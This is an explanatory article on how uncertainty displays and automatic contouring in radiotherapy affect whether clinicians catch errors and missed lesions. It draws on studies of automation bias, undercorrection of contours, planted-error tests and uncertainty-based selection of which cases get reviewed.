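A reviewer has to check each contour against the surrounding tissue and search the rest of the scan for tumour that has no contour. An uncertainty display can help with checking contours without helping the reviewer find missed tumour.

Suppose five networks outline our patient's tongue tumour the same way, but the final mask leaves out the node. What the reviewer sees depends on the display and on whether any network marked the node.

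| Display | Two of the five networks marked the node | No network marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Contour only | Nothing at the node | Nothing at the node |
| Contour coloured red where the networks disagree | Nothing, because the node has no contour | Nothing at the node |
| Uncertainty map of the whole scan | A bright spot in the neck | Nothing at the node |
| All five networks' contours | An outline of the node in two of them | Nothing at the node |
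| Warning flag for the whole case | Probably no flag, because the five masks overlap almost perfectly | No flag |
| Volume interval | 30 to 30.5 ml | 30 ml, with no range |

If no network marked the node, the reviewer can find it only by reading the scan. An unflagged case with a narrow volume interval might discourage a busy reviewer from doing so.

### What clinicians say they want

In *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues asked ten radiation oncologists and six radiation therapists to rate ten ways of showing uncertainty, each from 0 to 5. These clinicians worked at four hospitals that already used automatic contouring. Three of the hospitals are Dutch, and the fourth belongs to UCLouvain in Belgium, where the lead researcher works.

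| Display | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Contour in green where the software is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 |
| One green or red light for the whole structure | 3.23 |
| Contour in graded colours | 3.20 |
| Graded map that also covers the surrounding tissue | 3.11 |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
| Percentage for the whole structure | 1.73 |

Many participants preferred a simple green or red signal because a percentage leaves room for interpretation. But the favourite display colours only the contours the software has drawn, so it cannot alert clinicians to a lesion the software has not contoured.

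Some of the participants' suggestions for saving time would also make an omission harder to notice. Most liked the idea of alternative contours but ideally wanted the software to pick the best one, which would hide the disagreement between them. Some suggested hiding uncertainty where it hardly affects the dose. This is sensible for their example, a healthy organ far from the beams, but a missed node may lie in a low-dose region because nobody outlined it.

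The study tested only preferences. Participants judged written descriptions and illustrations rather than contours of real patients, and their ratings of time savings were guesses. Some discussed the displays with one another before scoring them. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues recommend testing the preferred displays on real cases.

### What an uncertainty map changed in practice

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four oncologists in Lund, Sweden, with 7 to 18 years' experience, edited automatically generated contours with and without an uncertainty map. The researchers had trained ten networks to outline the prostate and ten to outline the rectum, using MRI scans from 434 patients. They used scans from another 35 patients for the test.

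The oncologists first corrected the software's contours without a colour map. At least four weeks later, they received the same uncorrected contours with the map laid over the scan. Its colours showed the standard deviation of the ten networks' probabilities at each voxel, from blue where the networks agreed to red where they disagreed.

Three of the oncologists worked faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes, from 7 to 6, and from 6 to 4, which are reductions of 14% to 33%. The fourth only estimated the time, and gave the same estimate with and without the map.

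The uncertainty map changed the oncologists' edits most in areas of low uncertainty (standard deviation below 0.1), where they altered half as many prostate voxels as they had without the map. Rogowski and colleagues had expected them to concentrate on the uncertain areas. The researchers conclude that the map made the oncologists trust the software more where uncertainty was low. There was no clear pattern for the rectum.

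Making fewer edits with the map is an improvement only if the omitted edits were unnecessary. The study cannot show whether they were, because it compared the edited contours with the software's and with each other, but not with an independent reference. In one patient, the Dice score between the oncologist's prostate contour and the software's rose from 0.91 without the map to 0.98 with it. The oncologist may have made fewer unnecessary corrections, or may have left errors uncorrected.

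A lesion that all ten networks missed with equal confidence would also be blue on this map, so an oncologist who checks blue areas less carefully is most likely to overlook a mistake that all the networks share. The study also reported the drawback that inexperienced oncologists might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region.

People may also misjudge how much a map influences them. The oncologist who did not find the map helpful changed their ratings most when it was available. As a group, the four felt slightly less confident in their prostate contours with the map, although they changed less.

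The session with the map always came second, so practice or memory may explain some of the time saved. Nobody measured how much the same oncologist's edits would have varied between two sessions without a map. The networks were also trained on contours drawn at the same hospital. Rogowski and colleagues warn that where local practice differs from the training data, relying on the map could make clinicians overconfident in wrong contours. The target was the whole prostate, so there was no separate tumour for the software to omit.

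### Why corrections stop short

Even without an uncertainty map, clinicians tend to stay close to the contour they are given. The clearest measurement comes from *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026), a study in Essen, Germany. It tested how well 13 physicians corrected badly placed target contours for bladder cancer treatments that staff adapt to the patient's anatomy on the day.

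In these treatments, software transfers the target contour from one scan to the next. The researchers picked 13 stretches of contour where two transfer algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. Each physician corrected both versions in separate sessions, with the earlier scan alongside and without knowing which algorithm had produced each one. The researchers worked out the correct position by lining up nearby landmarks, such as bone, on the two scans.

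In 151 of the 169 pairs of corrected contours (89%), the version that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so a boundary that started 7 mm out of place would still be about 5 mm out. The remaining error ranged from 43% for the best physician to 100% for the worst.

The physicians made the larger correction to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 pairs, so they had not simply overlooked the errors, but they usually did not move the contour far enough. Physicians with less than two years of contouring experience left about 12 to 13 percentage points more of the error uncorrected than the others did. Merging all 13 physicians' versions into a consensus still left 62% of the error, so averaging did little to remove an error that everyone had started from.

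Correction improved the dose. With a 3 mm margin, the equivalent uniform dose was below 95% in 38% of the strips of target outside the worse algorithm's contour. After correction this fell to 23%, and with a 7 mm margin it fell to 8%. The strips were small, with a median volume of 1.4% of the target.

The researchers chose stretches of contour where the algorithms disagreed widely, all from one hospital, so the 70% figure may not apply to ordinary contours. The figure also describes misplaced lines rather than missing ones. A reviewer who undercorrects a misplaced line has at least looked at the right part of the scan, which may not happen when the software draws no line.

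### When agreement is not accuracy

Two oncologists who edit the same automatic contour tend to agree, whether or not the contour is right. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists contoured 15 prostate patients by hand and by editing contours from a commercial program. The Dice score between their targets rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the software.

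Three specialists then agreed on a reference contour for each patient. The edited contours of the target and rectum were generally no closer to this reference than the hand-drawn ones. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, may be one reason. Some studies could not detect this problem because they had no consensus reference. One systematic review, *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, lists such a study from 2023, which compared two oncologists' edits of automatic contours for 20 prostate patients.

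The same caution applies to a randomised trial presented in autumn 2026 and described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *AI Auto-Segmentation Narrows the Gap Between Trainee and Attending Contours* (2026). Sixteen trainees and junior doctors outlined the prostate on ultrasound in 36 brachytherapy patients, half by hand and half by editing software contours. With the software, they finished about six minutes sooner and their contours were closer to the versions a senior doctor approved.

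But the senior doctor produced each approved version by adjusting the trainee's contour, so the result shows that senior doctors changed less when the trainee had used software. If they corrected errors as incompletely as the physicians in Essen did, some of the agreement between the trainee's contour and the approved version could come from errors that both doctors had accepted.

### Whether reviewers notice what is missing

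Brain metastases are a better test than the prostate because a patient may have several and the software can miss one entirely. In *Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked ten radiologists to outline 203 metastases in 50 patients from five centres. Each radiologist worked both with and without software, in random order and at least six weeks apart.

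With the software, the radiologists' median Dice score rose from 0.87 to 0.92 and their median time per lesion fell from 140 to 75 seconds. The software alone scored 0.91, so the radiologists added little to its overlap with the reference. Among the assisted contours, those that took longer tended to be more accurate, so saving some of that time may have reduced accuracy.

These results cover overlap and time, but not how many metastases the radiologists left out. That number would be valuable because Luo and colleagues report that the software performed poorly on some metastases that people would find easy to identify, and that AI tools typically leave out lesions with a low signal. The metastases in the test were also larger on average than those in the training data, and large lesions are harder to overlook.

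In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists made more false-negative and more false-positive decisions when the AI result was wrong. They made fewer of both when the AI outlined the suspicious region. An outline gives a radiologist a specific area to check, but the software draws no outline around a tumour it has missed.

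In a study of 30 readers and 120 chest X-rays, described in RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), readers changed their answers more often and detected more cancers when they used a more accurate AI program. This is reassuring because it suggests that readers are less likely to follow poor software, but they may also be most inclined to accept the rare mistakes of good software.

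Researchers can plant errors to find out what reviewers miss. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, the first of four physicists to review a set of automatic contours found half of the planted errors. After a display fault interrupted the test, the researchers restarted it with fewer patients and one planted error, a gap where CT slices were missing. None of the physicists noticed it. The test was far too small to give a detection rate, but it shows that reviewers can fail to notice that something is missing.

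Clinicians may also notice an error and still approve the scan. In the same study, one of five radiation therapists who checked the CT scans named every planted error aloud, then got distracted and approved all the scans.

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) planted wrong prescriptions or margins in five of 20 automated prostate plans and asked five physicists to review the plans. Researchers could test uncertainty displays in a similar way, by erasing a lymph node from some contours and counting how often oncologists find it with and without an uncertainty map. To be realistic, the test would have to include nodes that the segmentation networks had really missed, because a map would probably still show an erased node that the networks had found.

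### Reviewing only part of the scan

Some systems save time by directing the reviewer to the slices most likely to contain errors. In *MISeg-Agent* (2026), three people each used such a system on 120 cases from collections of kidney and pancreas scans. The software scored likely errors and proposed corrections, which the users could accept or reject.

Over the 360 sessions, the users explicitly confirmed 2,129 of 92,160 slices, or 2.3%, and spent an average of 35 seconds per case. The final masks had a mean Dice score of 0.943, but the standard deviation of 0.144 suggests that some were much worse. The users may have looked at other slices without confirming them, but a tumour in a slice with no warning could still easily go unseen.

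The three users rejected 945 of 1,406 proposals, about two thirds. The user who accepted the largest share also had the lowest final mean Dice score, but three people are too few to show that accepting more proposals caused the lower score.

### Choosing which cases to review

A department could review only the cases in which the software's uncertainty is above a cut-off. *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, a 2026 conference paper by Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero, describes how to set the cut-off.

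The software makes several masks of each scan and combines them into a final one. Its certainty is the average Dice score between the final mask and the individual masks. Clinicians then choose a quality standard Q, such as a Dice score of 0.7 against the reference, and a tolerance R for poor outlines that pass without review. On labelled cases, the method looks for the certainty threshold t that passes the most good outlines within that tolerance:

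$$\text{maximise } P(\text{certainty} \ge t,\ \text{Dice} \ge Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{certainty} \ge t,\ \text{Dice} < Q) \le R$$

In the paper's example, which used abdominal CT scans and set Q = 0.7 and R = 5%, at least 27% of cases passed with a good outline (95% confidence). Up to 5% passed with a poor outline, and the remaining 68% or so needed review.

The table applies similar proportions to an invented group of 200 patients, 50 of whom have poor outlines. Each review takes six minutes.

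| Certainty needed to pass | Good outlines passed | Poor outlines passed | Cases reviewed | Review time | Share of passed outlines that are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 4 | 166 | 16.6 hours | 12% |
| 0.90 | 54 | 10 | 136 | 13.6 hours | 16% |
| 0.85 | 84 | 18 | 98 | 9.8 hours | 18% |
| 0.80 | 110 | 28 | 62 | 6.2 hours | 20% |

A tolerance of 5% allows ten poor outlines in 200 patients, so the department would choose a threshold of 0.90, which lets ten through. This saves 6.4 of the 20 hours needed to review everyone. Of the 136 cases reviewed, 96 already had a good outline. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would save another 3.8 hours but let through eight more poor outlines.

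The tolerance is a share of all patients, not of those whose outlines pass. At a threshold of 0.90, 64 outlines pass and ten of them are poor, which is 16%. Rimez and colleagues say that "less than 5%" of automated segmentations are poor in their own example, but their figures imply a similar 16% among the outlines that nobody reviews.

The tolerance is also less reliable than the conformal limits described earlier, because the method keeps the share of poor outlines below 5% in the test cases without accounting for chance variation in that share. Its confidence bounds cover only the share of good outlines passed and their average Dice score.

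How much work the method saves depends on the tumour. With a 3% tolerance for poor outlines and a standard of 0.7, more than half of the brain tumour cases could pass with good outlines. With a standard of 0.8, at most 40% could. For the pancreas, most versions of the method passed fewer good outlines than the number of poor ones the tolerance allowed, so Rimez and colleagues class those versions as unsafe.

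Our patient's outline would pass at every threshold in the table. The node is too small to lower the certainty or the Dice score much, so the outline would count as good and the statistics would record the case as a success despite the missed node. A department could instead class any outline that omits a lesion as poor. It would also need a certainty score that drops sharply when the networks disagree about a small lesion.

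Calculations like these usually assume that reviewers correct every poor outline they receive. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* acknowledges that its own results rest on this assumption and calls them a proxy for review rather than a study of readers. At a threshold of 0.90, 40 poor outlines go to review. If reviewers fixed only half of them, 30 of the 200 patients would still have a poor outline, three times as many as the tolerance suggests.

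### Getting a second opinion

A colleague's review can reveal omissions, as when the lung cancer clinicians described earlier discovered how many node regions they had left out.

*Safety is No Accident*, an American framework for radiotherapy quality, recommends that the treating oncologist review organ contours drawn by other staff. But in a 2020 survey, *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, only 19% of respondents said their clinic had a formal process for this. The figure covers healthy organs, so it does not measure how often colleagues check one another's tumour contours.

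The Essen results suggest that a second reviewer who starts from the existing contour may leave much of its error uncorrected. Reading the scan before seeing the contour would avoid this, but it would take longer.

Comparing the contour with one from a second program is a check that takes less effort. In *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues had two programs contour the same structure independently and treated a large difference as a sign that one contour was wrong. This detected errors with an accuracy above 0.9 for most targets and organs in the female pelvis. It cannot detect an omission that both programs make, and all five PET models described earlier missed some of the same lesions.

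### Uncertainty in other parts of radiotherapy

Researchers have tried these methods most on contouring. Wahid, Kaffey and Farris (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification*, screened 8,980 articles and found 56 studies of AI uncertainty in radiotherapy up to January 2024. Half were about automatic contouring, 13% were about generating one type of image from another, and 11% covered several applications.

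Only about seven of the studies (13%) used information about the radiation dose. Most of the studies aimed to detect failures, and Monte Carlo dropout was the most common technique. Wahid and colleagues called for research on other methods, including conformal prediction.

In 2026 Brodeur and colleagues applied conformal prediction to predicted doses, and Borden and colleagues applied it to organ contours in breast radiotherapy. Rogowski and colleagues describe their user study as the first to assess how displaying segmentation uncertainty affects oncologists in a clinical setting.

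### Who has to approve a contour

Automatic contouring systems assist clinicians but do not replace their approval. According to Guberina and colleagues, when adaptive radiotherapy systems have American clearance or a European CE mark, a qualified clinician must still review and approve the contours, and a physician and a medical physicist must both approve each new plan. British guidance also requires a professional to check every outline, so a department in Britain could use case flags to decide which outlines deserve the most attention, but not to skip the check.

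These rules rely on reviewers finding the errors. Guberina and colleagues propose enlarging the treatment margin to allow for errors that remain after review. A larger margin would help with a misplaced edge, but not with a missed node several centimetres away.

Arjmandi and colleagues point to a lack of standard methods for validating AI contouring tools, which makes the tools hard to compare. Rimez and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act and clinical trial guidelines require measurable indicators of performance and safety, which their method is meant to supply. Those indicators describe how a system performs across many patients, not how uncertain one patient's contour is.

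Korreman and Ren ask who is responsible when a clinician overlooks an uncertainty warning or the software fails to give one, and whether hospitals should keep the uncertainty map and the clinician's response in the medical record. Keeping them would help investigators trace how a tumour was missed, but could also influence how clinicians review the contours. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists made fewer false-positive decisions when the AI results were deleted than when they stayed on the patient's record.
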